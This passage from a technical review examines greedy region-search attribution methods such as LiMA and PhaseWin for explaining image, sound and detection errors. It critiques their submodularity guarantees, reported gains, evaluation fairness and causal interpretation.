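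The default setting takes 37% less time and loses 8% of the Insertion score. Doubling the number of candidates recovers little of the loss. A likely reason is that LiMA places regions at the bottom of the ranking while few others are visible, and some of these regions would have become useful later in combination with others. Someone who only needs to explain a few errors may therefore prefer plain greedy search.

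Going from 49 to 100 regions raised ImageBind's Insertion score on misclassified photos by 10%, from 0.468 to 0.514, but hardly changed it on correctly classified photos. The time per image rose from 20 to 158 seconds. Smaller regions may better separate suppressing evidence from supporting evidence. They also give the search many more combinations to choose from, which can raise the score even if the extra detail has no clear meaning.

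### A flaw in LiMA's displayed scores

A ranking alone does not show how much more important one region is than the next, so LiMA converts it into a map. The top region gets a fixed starting value, and each later region gets the previous value minus the absolute change in consistency plus collaboration:

$$a_i = a_{i-1} - \big|F(S_i) - F(S_{i-1})\big|$$

Here $S_i$ contains the top $i$ regions, and $F$ changes by the same amount as the unweighted sum of the two scores. Chen and colleagues reason that if adding a region changes $F$ little, that region must be about as important as the one before it. They use the absolute value so that a region with a harmful effect also gets a lower score.

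However, this treats a large gain like a large loss. In the constructed photo, scores start at 1 for the head, then fall to 0.4 for the wing and −0.3 for both background patches. The wing scores far below the head because of its gain of 0.6, although both regions affect the model identically. A region with no effect, ranked after the wing, would also get 0.4 and look as important as the wing.

With signed changes, the wing would appear slightly more important than the head and D1 would appear strongly negative, but D2 would look harmless. The flaw affects only the colours on the map, not the Insertion score or the average highest confidence.

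Chen and colleagues compared their scale with one that lowers the value by the same amount at every step. They measured how well the displayed importance correlated with the drop in score when regions were hidden. On CLIP, the correlation was 0.333 with their scale and 0.321 with equal steps, so their scale is only slightly better than using the ranks themselves.

### How PhaseWin avoids repeated scoring

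PhaseWin reduces the number of evaluations by remembering earlier gains instead of rescoring every region after each choice. Gu and colleagues divide the search into phases:

1. Screening: the method scores every remaining region and accepts the best one, whose gain becomes the reference for the phase.
2. Pruning: it keeps regions whose gain is above a set fraction of the reference, discards those below a much smaller fraction, and leaves the rest for the next phase.
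3. Window search: it takes the most promising regions that it kept, up to 16 at a time by default with 50 regions. It recalculates the gains of some of them and accepts or postpones each one. If a recalculated gain is too small, the phase ends.

On the constructed photo, PhaseWin screens the regions in four evaluations and accepts the head, which has a gain of 0.5. The wing also has a gain of 0.5 and stays in the pool, while pruning discards the background patches because their gains are zero. A fifth evaluation gives the wing a gain of 0.6, and PhaseWin accepts it. PhaseWin has then found the two regions that correct the prediction, using half as many evaluations as plain greedy search needs for a full ranking.

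Fractional thresholds fail once only suppressing regions, whose gains are negative, remain. If the best remaining gain is −0.5, a tenth of it is −0.05, and every remaining gain is below that threshold. Taken literally, the pruning rule then discards all the remaining regions at once. This does not affect the regions that recover the true class, but it leaves the suspect regions without a meaningful order.

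How much PhaseWin reduces the number of queries depends on the model and the task. On misclassified images with CLIP and the true class as the target, PhaseWin needed 1,046 queries on average, compared with 1,756 for greedy search. On correct predictions, it needed 872. With Grounding DINO, which locates objects named in a text, it needed 537 instead of 2,549. With Florence-2, another vision-language model, it still needed 2,184. PhaseWin is also somewhat less accurate than greedy search, and the loss is larger on errors.

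### The claim that greedy search is near-optimal

A greedy ranking could be far from the best one, since it never reconsiders a choice. The 2024 paper and the first version of the LiMA paper both argued that the objective's structure prevents this, because it is submodular. A set score is submodular if a region's marginal contribution never grows as more regions join the set:

$$F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\ \ge\ F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } i \notin T$$

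For such scores, a theorem from 1978 by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher limits how badly greedy search can do. Suppose that the score starts at zero and that adding a region never lowers it. The best set of $k$ regions must then contain at least one region that closes $1/k$ of the remaining gap to that set's score, and greedy search picks a region at least as good. After $k$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the gap is left, which is always below $1/e$. So

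$$F(S_k)\ \ge\ \Big(1 - \frac{1}{e}\Big) F(S_k^*)$$

where $S_k$ is the greedy choice and $S_k^*$ is the best set of $k$ regions. Greedy search therefore reaches at least 63% of the best possible score.

Chen and colleagues claimed this bound in 2024. For LiMA's two-ended search, they first claimed a slightly weaker bound, $1 - 1/e - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ shrinks as $n_p$ grows. They defined $1 - \epsilon$ as the probability that the unranked regions overlap with the best set, but the search makes no random choices, so it is unclear what this probability means.

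In June 2026, Gu and colleagues proved that the two-sided score $F$ can be submodular only if no regions interact in it. Three of the five authors, Li Liu, Xiaochun Cao and Hua Zhang, had also co-written the LiMA paper. The proof starts from the fact that a set and its complement always have the same total score:

$$F(S) + F(V \setminus S) = 2\,G(V)$$

To see this, write out both terms on the left. $G(S)$ and $G(V \setminus S)$ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so only $2\,G(V)$ remains. Gu and colleagues then apply the definition of submodularity to complements. The argument is shorter in terms of a single region $i$. Applying the identity to its marginal contribution when it joins last gives

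$$F(V) - F(V \setminus \{i\}) = \big[2G(V) - F(\emptyset)\big] - \big[2G(V) - F(\{i\})\big] = F(\{i\}) - F(\emptyset)$$

If a region's marginal contribution is the same when it joins last as when it joins first, and never grows as more regions join before it, then it can't shrink either, because it would have to grow again to return to its first value. If this holds for every region, each one's marginal contribution is the same in every context, and ranking the regions only requires scoring each of them once.

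The constructed photo has this symmetry but is not submodular. D1 contributes 0 when it joins first, −0.7 after the head and the wing, and 0 again when it joins last. The wing contributes 0.5 when it joins first and 0.6 after the head.

The proof assumes that the two terms have equal weight, so it does not directly cover LiMA's weights of 20 and 5 or the two smaller scores. LiMA's guarantee still fails with those weights, because the two main terms together can be submodular only if $G$ has no positive interactions, and the constructed photo has several. For example, the wing's weighted contribution grows from 8.5 when it is added first to 10.5 when it is added after the head.

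Gu and colleagues also argue that real models do not have a submodular $G$, since regions can duplicate each other in one image and depend on each other in another. If the score were submodular and never fell, each greedy gain would be no larger than the one before, so the curve of the target score would rise steeply at first and then flatten. On one image, Grounding DINO's curve roughly had this shape, with some local exceptions, but Florence-2's bent the other way, with the largest gains coming late. One image does not characterise either model, but Florence-2's curve is enough to refute the claim that the score is submodular on every image.

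For errors, the requirement that the score never falls is at least as serious a problem, because the true-class score has to fall again after a successful correction. In the constructed photo, $F$ also falls, from 1.1 to 0.4. LiMA's original proofs avoid this problem by assuming that every added region contributes to the interpretation, which excludes the suppressing regions that failure attribution is supposed to find. The proofs also assume that the gradient weakens as the set grows, which is close to assuming the diminishing returns they are meant to prove.

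In the current version of the LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues no longer claim that the objective is submodular or that it never falls, and they drop the bound. They describe the search as inspired by submodular optimisation and justify it by its measured results. Losing the guarantee does not make the rankings worse, but a high score no longer rules out a much better ranking.

### PhaseWin's own guarantee

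Gu and colleagues replace the old guarantee with a new one, which rests on three assumptions:

- Blocks: the regions form $q$ groups, such as the parts of an object. $F$ never falls, and it consists of a submodular score for which blocks have at least one visible region, plus a small remainder. A region that joins an already visible block adds at most $\varepsilon$, which is less than any new block would add.
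- Safe pruning: the method never discards the last remaining region of a block that is not yet visible.
- Alignment: $F$ stays between two increasing linear functions of $G$, so that a high $F$ implies a reasonably high $G$.

Under the first two assumptions, the first $k$ regions that PhaseWin chooses satisfy

$$F(S_k)\ \ge\ C_k\,\big[F(S_k^*) - k\,\varepsilon\big]$$

The factor $C_k$ depends on how strict the selection and pruning thresholds are. It approaches $1 - 1/e$ when the method always chooses nearly the best region and discards almost nothing. Under the third assumption, a similar bound holds for $G$, with extra constants. Gu and colleagues also prove that the search needs at most $q + 1$ phases, so if the number of blocks and the window size stay fixed, the number of evaluations grows linearly with the number of regions rather than quadratically.

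Their example shows why alignment is necessary. Suppose $n$ regions lie in a row, and $G$ counts the neighbouring pairs in which exactly one region is visible. Swapping the visible and hidden regions does not change $G$, and $G$ is zero for the full image, so $F$ is zero for every set and the search has no basis for choosing between regions. Revealing the regions from left to right never raises $G$ above 1, although showing every other region would give $n - 1$.

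However, the block assumption conflicts with the identity that Gu and colleagues used to refute submodularity. If a block contains more than one region, each of them adds more than $\varepsilon$ when it joins first, because it makes a new block visible, but at most $\varepsilon$ when it joins last, because its block is already visible. The identity requires these two contributions to be equal, so the assumption can hold only if every block consists of a single region.

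In that case $q$ equals the number of regions, and the bound on evaluations becomes quadratic again. A region's marginal contribution could also vary by at most $2\varepsilon$ between contexts, so the guarantee covers only images whose regions barely interact. The guarantee could apply more widely if PhaseWin searched on $G$ alone, because the identity would no longer hold. Even then, the true-class score on a misclassified image would violate the requirement that the score never falls.

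The measured savings do not depend on these proofs. With the window size fixed at 16, Gu and colleagues increased the number of regions for Grounding DINO from 50 to 100. PhaseWin's queries rose by a factor of 2.2, from 537 to 1,193, while greedy search's rose by a factor of 4, from 2,549 to 10,100.

### When greedy search fails

Without a general guarantee, greedy search can miss a correction. Suppose a misclassified photo shows a bird's head (A) and wing (B), two background patches (D1 and D2) and a branch (C). The true class scores 0.9 if A and B are visible and D1 and D2 are hidden, and 0 otherwise. The branch always adds 0.05. The full photo scores 0.05. Hiding both background patches would raise the score to 0.95.

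Greedy search on $F$ chooses the branch first, because it adds 0.1 and every other region adds nothing. At the second step, A, B, D1 and D2 are tied at zero, because the head adds nothing without the wing and a background patch doesn't lower the score until both bird parts are present. If the search chooses A, B adds 0.9 at the next step and the photo's true class recovers. If it chooses D1, no later step can bring the score above 0.05, because the search never removes a region from the set.

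With ties broken at random, the search finds the correction half the time. If there were ten interchangeable background patches instead of two, it would succeed one time in six. LiMA's search from the bottom does not help, because the four regions also tie there. PhaseWin does worse than plain greedy search on this photo, because its pruning step discards all four regions as soon as PhaseWin accepts the branch.

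Exact ties are unlikely in a real network, but when regions' scores differ only slightly, the choice between them can be just as arbitrary. This would be hardest to notice when the model's prediction is wrong, because a failed search and an image with no recoverable evidence both produce a low curve.

Some of PhaseWin's losses on real images have a similar cause. Gu and colleagues compared it with greedy search on 27,000 combinations of image, model and target class. In 13.1% of them, greedy search's Insertion score was more than 0.10 higher, and these cases accounted for 54% of greedy search's total advantage. In the cases that Gu and colleagues examined, a region's early gain poorly predicted its later contribution, so PhaseWin postponed regions that turned out to be decisive.

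The PhaseWin paper attributes the gaps between PhaseWin and greedy search to divisions that split the evidence into too many fragments. For the three images with the largest gaps, using fewer regions brought PhaseWin close to greedy search. Using fewer regions may not help explain errors in general, since LiMA's results on misclassified photos improved with more regions.

Testing pairs of regions would solve the constructed case. After the branch is chosen, adding the head and the wing together gains 0.9, and no other pair gains anything. But with 49 regions, the step after the first choice would require testing 1,128 pairs. At two queries each, that is 2,256 queries, nearly as many as a complete greedy ranking takes, and the test would still miss any correction that needs three regions at once.

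## What the comparisons on misclassified inputs show

Three papers compare attribution methods on inputs that a model got wrong: the 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, their LiMA paper, and the PhaseWin paper by Gu and colleagues. In each, the paper's own search method scores higher than the other researchers' methods it was tested against. The size of the lead depends on the measure, the regions and the competing method.

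### The first test, on bird photos

In their 2024 test on 400 misclassified bird photos, Chen and colleagues mainly used ResNet-101, with the true class as the target. They compared their search with HSIC attribution and two variants of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. The search forms its regions from an existing map, so they ran it once from each of the three methods' maps.

The search, starting from the HSIC map, raised the average peak confidence for the true class from 0.249 to 0.451. With at most 25% of the photo visible, the rise was smaller, from 0.171 to 0.243. Without that limit, the three existing methods had average peaks between 0.249 and 0.265. A method's peak can't fall below the full photo's score, so these methods may have found little that worked better than showing the whole photo.

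The Insertion score rose from 0.1446 with HSIC to 0.1772 with the search, a gain of 22.5%. Chen and colleagues report 18.4%, apparently because they divided the increase by the new score rather than the old one. They repeated the error in their conference slides, which give an average Insertion gain of 40.8% over the three methods. The corrected average is 42.2%, so they slightly understated their result.

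The gains varied by network. On three other convolutional networks, the search raised HSIC's highest confidence by 23% to 84% but its Insertion score by only 5% to 18%.

The 2024 comparison on errors left out RISE, which turned out to be a stronger competitor. In the LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues report results for RISE on misclassified bird photos. The scores for HSIC and the Grad-CAM variants match those from 2024, so the photos are probably the same. On ResNet-101, RISE scored 0.224 on Insertion, against 0.177 for the 2024 search, and it also scored higher on the other two networks in that comparison. The 2024 search had the higher peak on two of the three networks. It improved on the maps it started from, but it did not consistently beat the best existing method.

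### LiMA on photos, sound and lung tissue

Chen and colleagues tested LiMA on a much wider range of errors, always with the true class as the target:

- 2,000 ImageNet photos per model, two from each class
- one sound clip from each of the 309 classes in VGG-Sound, a collection of labelled recordings
- 1,000 images of lung tissue, which belong to three classes
- 400 bird photos per network

The table compares LiMA with the best method from other researchers in each test. LiMA's regions are superpixels for images and 100 patches of the spectrogram for sound. The highest confidence is the maximum over selections of any size, up to the whole input.

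| Inputs and model | Best other method | Its highest confidence | LiMA's highest confidence | Its Insertion | LiMA's Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, CLIP with ViT-L | RISE | 0.488 | 0.758 | 0.183 | 0.479 |
| Photos, ImageBind | RISE | 0.516 | 0.756 | 0.224 | 0.468 |
| Photos, LanguageBind | EAC | 0.425 | 0.598 | 0.172 | 0.348 |
| Sound, ImageBind | Integrated Gradients | 0.390 | 0.503 | 0.046 | 0.181 |
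| Sound, LanguageBind | Integrated Gradients | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.115 | 0.302 |
| Lung tissue, QuiltNet | RISE | 0.517 | 0.692 | 0.147 | 0.340 |
| Birds, ResNet-101 | RISE | 0.381 | 0.600 | 0.224 | 0.369 |
| Birds, MobileNetV2 | RISE | 0.428 | 0.628 | 0.257 | 0.345 |
| Birds, EfficientNetV2-M | RISE | 0.370 | 0.486 | 0.227 | 0.352 |

LanguageBind, like ImageBind, represents several kinds of data in one space. QuiltNet is a vision-language model for tissue images. EAC estimates Shapley values for the image regions that Segment Anything produces.

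LiMA leads in every row. The average highest confidence doesn't show how many predictions became correct, but it does set a minimum. Let $q$ be the share of images whose peak is above 0.5, which guarantees that the true class became the prediction. Their peaks are at most 1 and all the others are at most 0.5, so the average $\bar H$ is at most $q + 0.5(1-q)$. This gives

$$q \ge 2\bar H - 1$$

On CLIP, LiMA therefore corrected at least 51% of the errors at some point in its ranking. With at most a quarter of the photo visible, its average peak was 0.568, which means it corrected at least 13%. Both true shares could be much higher. RISE's corresponding averages, 0.488 and 0.271, are too low to guarantee any corrections.

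The audio results are weaker than they appear in the table. LiMA's average peak on ImageBind was only 0.096 with a quarter of the spectrogram visible and 0.198 with half visible. For most clips, LiMA did not find a small part of the sound that was enough for the true class. Integrated Gradients reached 0.078 with three quarters visible and 0.390 with everything visible, so most of its peak came from nearly complete clips.

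On the lung images, a model without useful input might give each of the three classes a probability of about a third, so Integrated Gradients' peak of 0.301 may mean very little. LiMA's peak of 0.692 is well above a third, and LiMA had already reached 0.622 with a quarter of the image visible.

### Percentages that don't match the tables

In their text on sound clips, Chen and colleagues report that LiMA's highest confidence beat RISE's by 28.8% on ImageBind and 35.6% on LanguageBind, but these percentages match the table's rows for Integrated Gradients. The table's scores for RISE give gains of 97% and 106%. The same mix-up affects Insertion, where the reported gains of 294% and 162% should be 371% and 202%. For lung tissue, they report gains over HSIC of 39.2% in highest confidence and 137.5% in Insertion, while the table gives 37.9% and 131.7%.

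The choice of baseline matters more than these slips. Chen and colleagues measure LiMA's gain on the bird photos against HSIC, which they call the state of the art, although RISE scored higher than HSIC on all three networks. For ResNet-101 with Segment Anything regions, LiMA's highest confidence was 217.5% above HSIC's but 108% above RISE's.

This also inflates the paper's main figure for errors, an average gain of 86.1% in highest confidence over state-of-the-art methods. That figure equals the mean of the nine gains in the text, one for each row of the table above. Six of the nine use Segment Anything regions, which gave higher peaks than superpixels. Comparing LiMA with the best other method in every row reduces the average gain to 58%, and using the superpixel results from the table reduces it to 42%, which is still a substantial lead but about half the published figure.

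### Region type and number

On CLIP, switching from superpixels to Segment Anything raised LiMA's highest confidence from 0.758 to 0.788 but lowered its Insertion score from 0.479 to 0.415. Chen and colleagues credit the higher confidence to regions that follow meaningful objects and blame the lower Insertion score on oversized regions. On the bird photos, however, Segment Anything also gave the better Insertion score on two of the three networks.

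The choice between Segment Anything and superpixels can greatly change the explanation of a single image. Chen and colleagues selected six examples to show the problem, so these examples may not be typical. For a photo of a toaster, the regions LiMA selected covered 5.5% of the image with Segment Anything and 96% with superpixels. For a ruddy turnstone, a shorebird, they covered 84% with Segment Anything and 26% with superpixels. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting oversized segments into superpixels, or combining both kinds of region and choosing the settings on separate data.

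On inputs that ImageBind misclassified, LiMA kept improving as the number of superpixels rose to 121, the most Chen and colleagues tried. With 121 superpixels, it reached a highest confidence of 0.825 and an Insertion score of 0.529.

The 2024 method showed a different pattern on the bird photos when Chen and colleagues used plain square patches. Going from 25 to 144 patches raised the highest confidence from 0.451 to 0.547, but the Insertion score fell from 0.171 to 0.125. The highest confidence with a quarter of the photo visible also fell, from 0.260 to 0.167. Small patches may contain too little evidence to guide the first choices, especially since the 2024 objective gave full weight to two scores that ignore the target class. The two tests also used different models and photos, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of regions.

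### Whether the lead grows on errors

Gu and colleagues compared correct and wrong predictions more directly. For each wrong prediction, they used both the wrong class and the true class as attribution targets. They converted every method's map into a ranking of the same 50 superpixels, so no method benefited from the shape of its regions.

On CLIP with ViT-L, greedy search had an Insertion score of 0.824 on correct predictions, and RISE 0.636. On errors, greedy search scored 0.684 and RISE 0.413 for the wrong class, and 0.483 and 0.199 for the true class. The ratio between the methods' scores grows from 1.3 to 1.7 to 2.4. The absolute difference grows more slowly, from 0.19 to 0.27 to 0.28.

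The ratio exaggerates the change because RISE's score becomes so small. Greedy search closes 52% of the gap between RISE's score and a perfect score of 1 on correct predictions, 46% for the wrong class and 35% for the true class, so by this measure its lead shrinks on errors. This measure is not neutral either, since no ranking could reach a score of 1. Greedy search is clearly better than RISE in all three settings, but whether its advantage is greater on errors depends on the measure used.

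Results on the other two networks are also mixed. On ResNet-101, the difference grows from 0.18 on correct predictions to 0.29 on errors, for both the wrong class and the true class. On the ResNet-101 version of CLIP, it is 0.19 on correct predictions and, on errors, 0.23 for the wrong class and 0.18 for the true class.

The LiMA paper's results on bird photos are ambiguous in the same way. With ResNet-101, Chen and colleagues found Insertion scores of 0.775 for LiMA and 0.722 for the next-best method on correct predictions, and 0.369 and 0.224 on wrong ones. LiMA's lead is almost three times as large on wrong predictions, and its relative gain rises from 7% to 65%. But in both cases, LiMA closes 19% of the gap between the next-best score and 1.

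Among the other methods, HSIC declines the most on misclassified inputs. Gu and colleagues found that it beat RISE on CLIP's correct predictions, scoring 0.676 against 0.636, but scored well below RISE for the true class on errors, at 0.145 against 0.199. This is probably because HSIC can give a high rank to regions that lower the class's score, and such regions matter more when the model has predicted another class. The gradient method Grad-ECLIP scored 0.183 on the same errors, close to RISE.

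Averaged over the three networks, PhaseWin reached 95% of greedy search's Insertion score on correct predictions. On misclassified inputs, it reached 93% for the wrong class and 87% for the true class. Its true-class score on CLIP was 0.429, still more than twice that of RISE.

### Failures in object detection

An object detector can fail in more ways than a classifier, because it has to find an object as well as name it. Gu and colleagues tested three kinds of failure with Grounding DINO:

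- The detector picks the wrong object for a description, such as one of several people in a photo.
- It finds the object but assigns it to the wrong category.
- It doesn't detect the object at all.

The descriptions came from RefCOCO, and the other failures came from MS COCO, which has common objects, and from the rare categories of LVIS. The score was the detector's confidence in the target object.

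Greedy search with 100 regions had a higher Insertion score than RISE in all five tests. When the detector picked the wrong object, the scores were 0.50 for greedy search and 0.35 for RISE. When it assigned the wrong category, they were 0.34 and 0.22 on MS COCO and 0.18 and 0.12 on LVIS. When it missed an object, they were 0.21 and 0.15 on MS COCO and 0.12 and 0.07 on LVIS.

These leads are smaller than those on CLIP's classification errors. For undetected objects, they are also only about half as large as the leads on correct detections from the same collections. The search often failed to make the detector confident. On undetected LVIS objects, the highest confidence greedy search reached averaged 0.18, so at most 36% of these objects can have reached 0.5.

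Greedy search was not always the best method. With 100 regions, PhaseWin slightly outperformed it when the detector picked the wrong object (0.505 against 0.498) and on undetected MS COCO objects (0.216 against 0.210). With 50 regions, PhaseWin and RISE had the same highest confidence on undetected LVIS objects (0.131). PhaseWin's score of 0.0069 for these objects when only the category counts is probably a misprint, because the other two search results in that column are 0.13 and 0.19.

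Gu and colleagues report that PhaseWin needs up to 29 times fewer model evaluations than greedy search on detection tasks. That figure compares PhaseWin with 50 regions (348 evaluations) to greedy search with 100 regions (10,100 evaluations). With 100 regions for both, PhaseWin needed 1,509 evaluations on the same failures, 6.7 times fewer than greedy search.

### How fair the comparisons are

The methods had different query budgets. In the LiMA paper's tests on correctly classified photos, Chen and colleagues gave RISE and HSIC 500 queries each and Kernel SHAP 1,000, while LiMA used 1,660. With 100 sound patches, LiMA used 5,960 queries, about twelve times as many as RISE. Methods based on random masks might have done better with more samples.

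For CLIP, the PhaseWin paper largely rules out this explanation. Gu and colleagues gave RISE 5,000 masks, nearly three times as many queries as greedy search used and almost five times as many as PhaseWin. RISE's Insertion score for the true class was 0.199, compared with 0.183 in the LiMA paper, and its highest confidence was 0.454, compared with 0.488. The two papers used different samples of errors and slightly different regions, so these numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that using ten times as many masks as in the LiMA paper did little to help RISE. This fits the earlier argument that more samples can't correct a ranking that averaging has spoiled. The sound and lung results have no such check, and the sound comparison is the least secure because its budgets differed so much.

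How each method uses its queries matters more than how many it makes. Greedy search chooses regions largely by the same target-class score that Insertion then averages, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that region search is closely aligned with the test. RISE and HSIC don't adjust their rankings to the test in this way, so part of any lead greedy search has over them comes from the design of the comparison.

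Two controls would help separate this effect from a real improvement. Researchers could spend the same number of queries on random rankings and keep the one with the best Insertion score. They could also search with one baseline, such as black pixels, and score the ranking with another, such as a blurred image. If the lead then disappeared, the search would mainly have found regions that suit one way of masking. If the lead remained, it would still be unclear whether the regions caused the error.

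Chance is a less serious concern. A score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so an average over 2,000 images has a standard error of at most about 0.011, far smaller than the differences of 0.27 and 0.28 on CLIP. For 309 sound clips, the standard error is at most about 0.028, still small compared with LiMA's lead of 0.11 in highest confidence on ImageBind.

Hua Zhang and Xiaochun Cao co-wrote all three papers, so agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups would be. All three methods have published code, so other groups can repeat the tests.

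The models in the failure tests all date from 2024 or earlier. Gu and colleagues also tested a newer vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, by attributing words in its captions for 275 photos. Greedy search beat RISE on the 7-billion-parameter version, with an Insertion score of 0.628 against 0.554. Gu and colleagues did not select these captions for being wrong, so the result doesn't show how well greedy search would explain this model's errors.

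## Whether a region found this way caused the error

A search that corrects a prediction ends with a masked image that the model classifies correctly. In 2024, Chen and colleagues called the dark part of such an image "the cause of the incorrect prediction of the model". In the current LiMA paper, they instead interpret the regions as "model-level counterfactual evidence, not as formally identified causes". But one paragraph earlier, they still write that LiMA can "pinpoint the causes of the model's incorrect predictions".

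### What hiding regions establishes

Let $V$ be the set of all regions, $S$ the regions left visible, $t$ the true class and $w$ the wrongly predicted one. In the LiMA paper's illustrations, a correction consists of two results:

$$f_t(V) < f_w(V), \qquad f_t(S) > f_w(S)$$

Anyone can check this by running the model on the original image and on the copy with regions hidden. The two images differ only in those regions, so replacing their content with the baseline changed which of the two classes scores higher. A third class could still score higher than both.

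In this narrow sense the result is causal, because a deliberate change to the input changed the output. Sarpong and Commey define a causal effect similarly, as the change in a prediction under an outside intervention on a feature. They warn that most attribution methods only compute associations relative to some reference, which become causal under assumptions that researchers rarely state. But people investigating an error usually want to know about the scene, such as whether the model would have recognised the bird in other surroundings, and replacing pixels with black does not test that.

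The dark part of the image can also be much larger than the region that caused the error. If a quarter of a photo is enough to recover the true class, the other three quarters are dark, and most of that area may be harmless. Suppose the constructed bird photo had ten extra patches with no effect on the model. With only the head (A) and the wing (B) visible, twelve patches would be dark, but only two of them, the background patches D1 and D2, would affect the prediction.

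Two tests that take little compute would help identify which dark regions caused the error. The first reveals the dark regions one at a time alongside the selected ones and checks whether the error returns. In the constructed photo, it returns for D1 and for D2, but not for the ten harmless patches. The second starts from the full photo and hides only the suspect regions, which raises the true class's score from 0.2 to 0.9. If a search selects 12 of 49 regions, the two tests together take 38 runs of the model. The tests can still miss regions that bring the error back only in combination.

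The selected region can also be too large. The LiMA paper describes it as the minimal region required to recover the correct prediction, but greedy search doesn't guarantee that it is minimal. In the earlier branch example, the search selects the branch first, although the head and the wing are enough without it.

### A search graded by its own objective

The previous comparisons leave open how much of LiMA's lead comes from searching for nearly the same quantity that the tests measure. A later paper by the same lead author makes the overlap explicit. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, define the ideal ranking as the one that maximises the sum of $F(S_r)$ over all its steps, where $S_r$ contains the first $r$ regions and

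$$F(S) = f_t(S) + 1 - f_t(V \setminus S)$$

For $N$ regions of equal size, the definitions of the Insertion and Deletion scores turn this sum into

$$\sum_{r=1}^{N} F(S_r) = N\,(\text{Ins} - \text{Del} + 1) + f_t(V) - f_t(\emptyset)$$

Only Ins and Del depend on the ranking, so the ideal ranking is by definition the one with the largest Insertion score minus Deletion score. For the order A, B, D1, D2 in the constructed photo, both sides equal 5.6. LiMA's own objective uses weighted similarities instead of probabilities, so it matches these scores less closely, but a good search must still produce good scores. The scores therefore can't count as separate evidence that the regions caused the error.

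This objection weakens comparisons between methods more than any single correction. If a model predicts the true class for a masked image, that result is true of the model no matter how the search found the mask.

μFidelity, the correlation with lost score that Chen and colleagues also used to check LiMA's displayed scores, is a less circular measure. On correctly classified photos, it mostly erases LiMA's lead. LiMA scores 0.333 on the vision-transformer version of CLIP, against 0.324 for RISE. On ResNet-101 it scores 0.420, well below HSIC attribution's 0.581. Chen and colleagues point out that μFidelity suits models whose output is a linear combination of regions, which is not how real networks work. The flaw in LiMA's displayed scores may also lower its result. Still, LiMA's advantage depends heavily on the choice of test.

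### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

A high score for the true class may not mean that the model has recognised the object. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a classifier confident. Let $x_S$ be an image in which the average pixel value replaces everything outside the set $S$. A sufficient input subset is a minimal $S$ with

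$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a confidence threshold, such as 0.99. Their search starts from the full image and repeatedly removes the pixel whose loss lowers the score least, so it is a relative of greedy search that runs in the opposite direction.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes, these subsets averaged less than 5% of the image and look like scattered dots. When the researchers kept only 5% of the pixels in every test image, the networks classified the remaining pixels as accurately as the full images and were slightly more confident, by 0.01 to 0.04 on average. Four people who tried to classify 100 such images could not make out meaningful features at this level of masking. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a model finds strong evidence for a class in pixels where a person sees none.

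The dots carry real statistical patterns, since new networks trained only on such subsets did well on the subsets of unseen test images. But the patterns are specific to a model. One network classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, while a second copy, which differed only in its random starting point, scored 25.8% on the same subsets, compared with 10% for guessing. Misclassifications also often relied on smaller and more spurious subsets than correct predictions did.

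Carter and colleagues always ran their search for the class the model had predicted, even when it was wrong, so that the true label could not influence which pixels were kept. LiMA's failure experiments instead search for the true class, so the label does influence the result, and a search with enough freedom could find some pattern for almost any label.

LiMA's search is much more constrained, however. There are roughly $10^{87}$ ways to keep 51 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but only about $6 \times 10^{14}$ subsets of 49 regions, and LiMA tries fewer than a thousand of them. Each region is a connected patch of about 1,000 pixels in a standard photo, large enough to show an eye or part of a wing. Overinterpretation is therefore less likely with LiMA than with single pixels, but the results on dots don't establish how much less. Overinterpretation could also account for part of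 LiMA's gain from finer regions.

A useful check would be to show the selected regions to a second, separately trained network. If that network also predicts the true class, the regions probably contain something that belongs to the class. If it doesn't, the selection may still correctly describe the first model, whose error we are trying to explain.

### Images unlike anything the model has seen

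Missingness bias, the skew that masks introduce into predictions, could also produce misleading corrections. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured it by removing 16-by-16-pixel patches from ImageNet photos. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50. For a small vision transformer, they dropped the patches from the input, so it contained no black areas.

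ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, when half of each image was blacked out at random. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones, even when the least important patches were removed first. The vision transformer mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class.

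The bias also affected the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would. In a removal test, removing the regions ranked highest by random explanations changed the network's predictions about as quickly as removing those ranked highest by LIME. For the vision transformer with dropped patches, its own LIME explanations clearly outperformed random ones.

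This bias makes a fall in the wrong class's score weaker evidence than a rise in the true class's score. A fall after hiding part of the photo means little, because black patches can pull a convolutional network away from almost any class. But the bias pushes predictions towards mazes and crossword puzzles, so it doesn't explain why a particular bird species should reach 0.9. It might explain a rise if the true class resembles the mask or if its training photos often have dark surroundings. Comparing only two classes is also risky here, because the true class can overtake the wrong one while "crossword puzzle" scores higher than both.

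Chen and colleagues include a confidence score in LiMA's objective partly to keep the selected regions similar to the images the model was trained on. The score probably does little to ensure this, because its weight is tiny and the networks that Carter and colleagues tested were more confident on 5% of the pixels than on natural photos.

Retraining can also bring masked images into the training distribution. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), an evaluation that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains new copies of a model on images with blacked-out pixels. Jain and colleagues similarly trained the ResNet with half of the patches removed, and many more patches could then be removed before its predictions changed. Retraining is useful for comparing attribution methods, but less so for explaining an error, because the retrained network is a different model and may not make the same mistake.

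For vision transformers, dropping the hidden patches avoids most of the problem without retraining. LiMA could do this when its regions follow the model's grid of patches, but its published experiments on transformers fill the hidden regions with zeros.

### More than one correction for the same error

Greedy search returns a single ranking, although several different selections may correct the same prediction. In the constructed photo, the model gives the true class when it is shown only the head, only the wing, or both. These selections include different parts of the bird, but they all hide D1 and D2. Comparing them helps in this example, because the regions they all hide are exactly the ones that caused the error.

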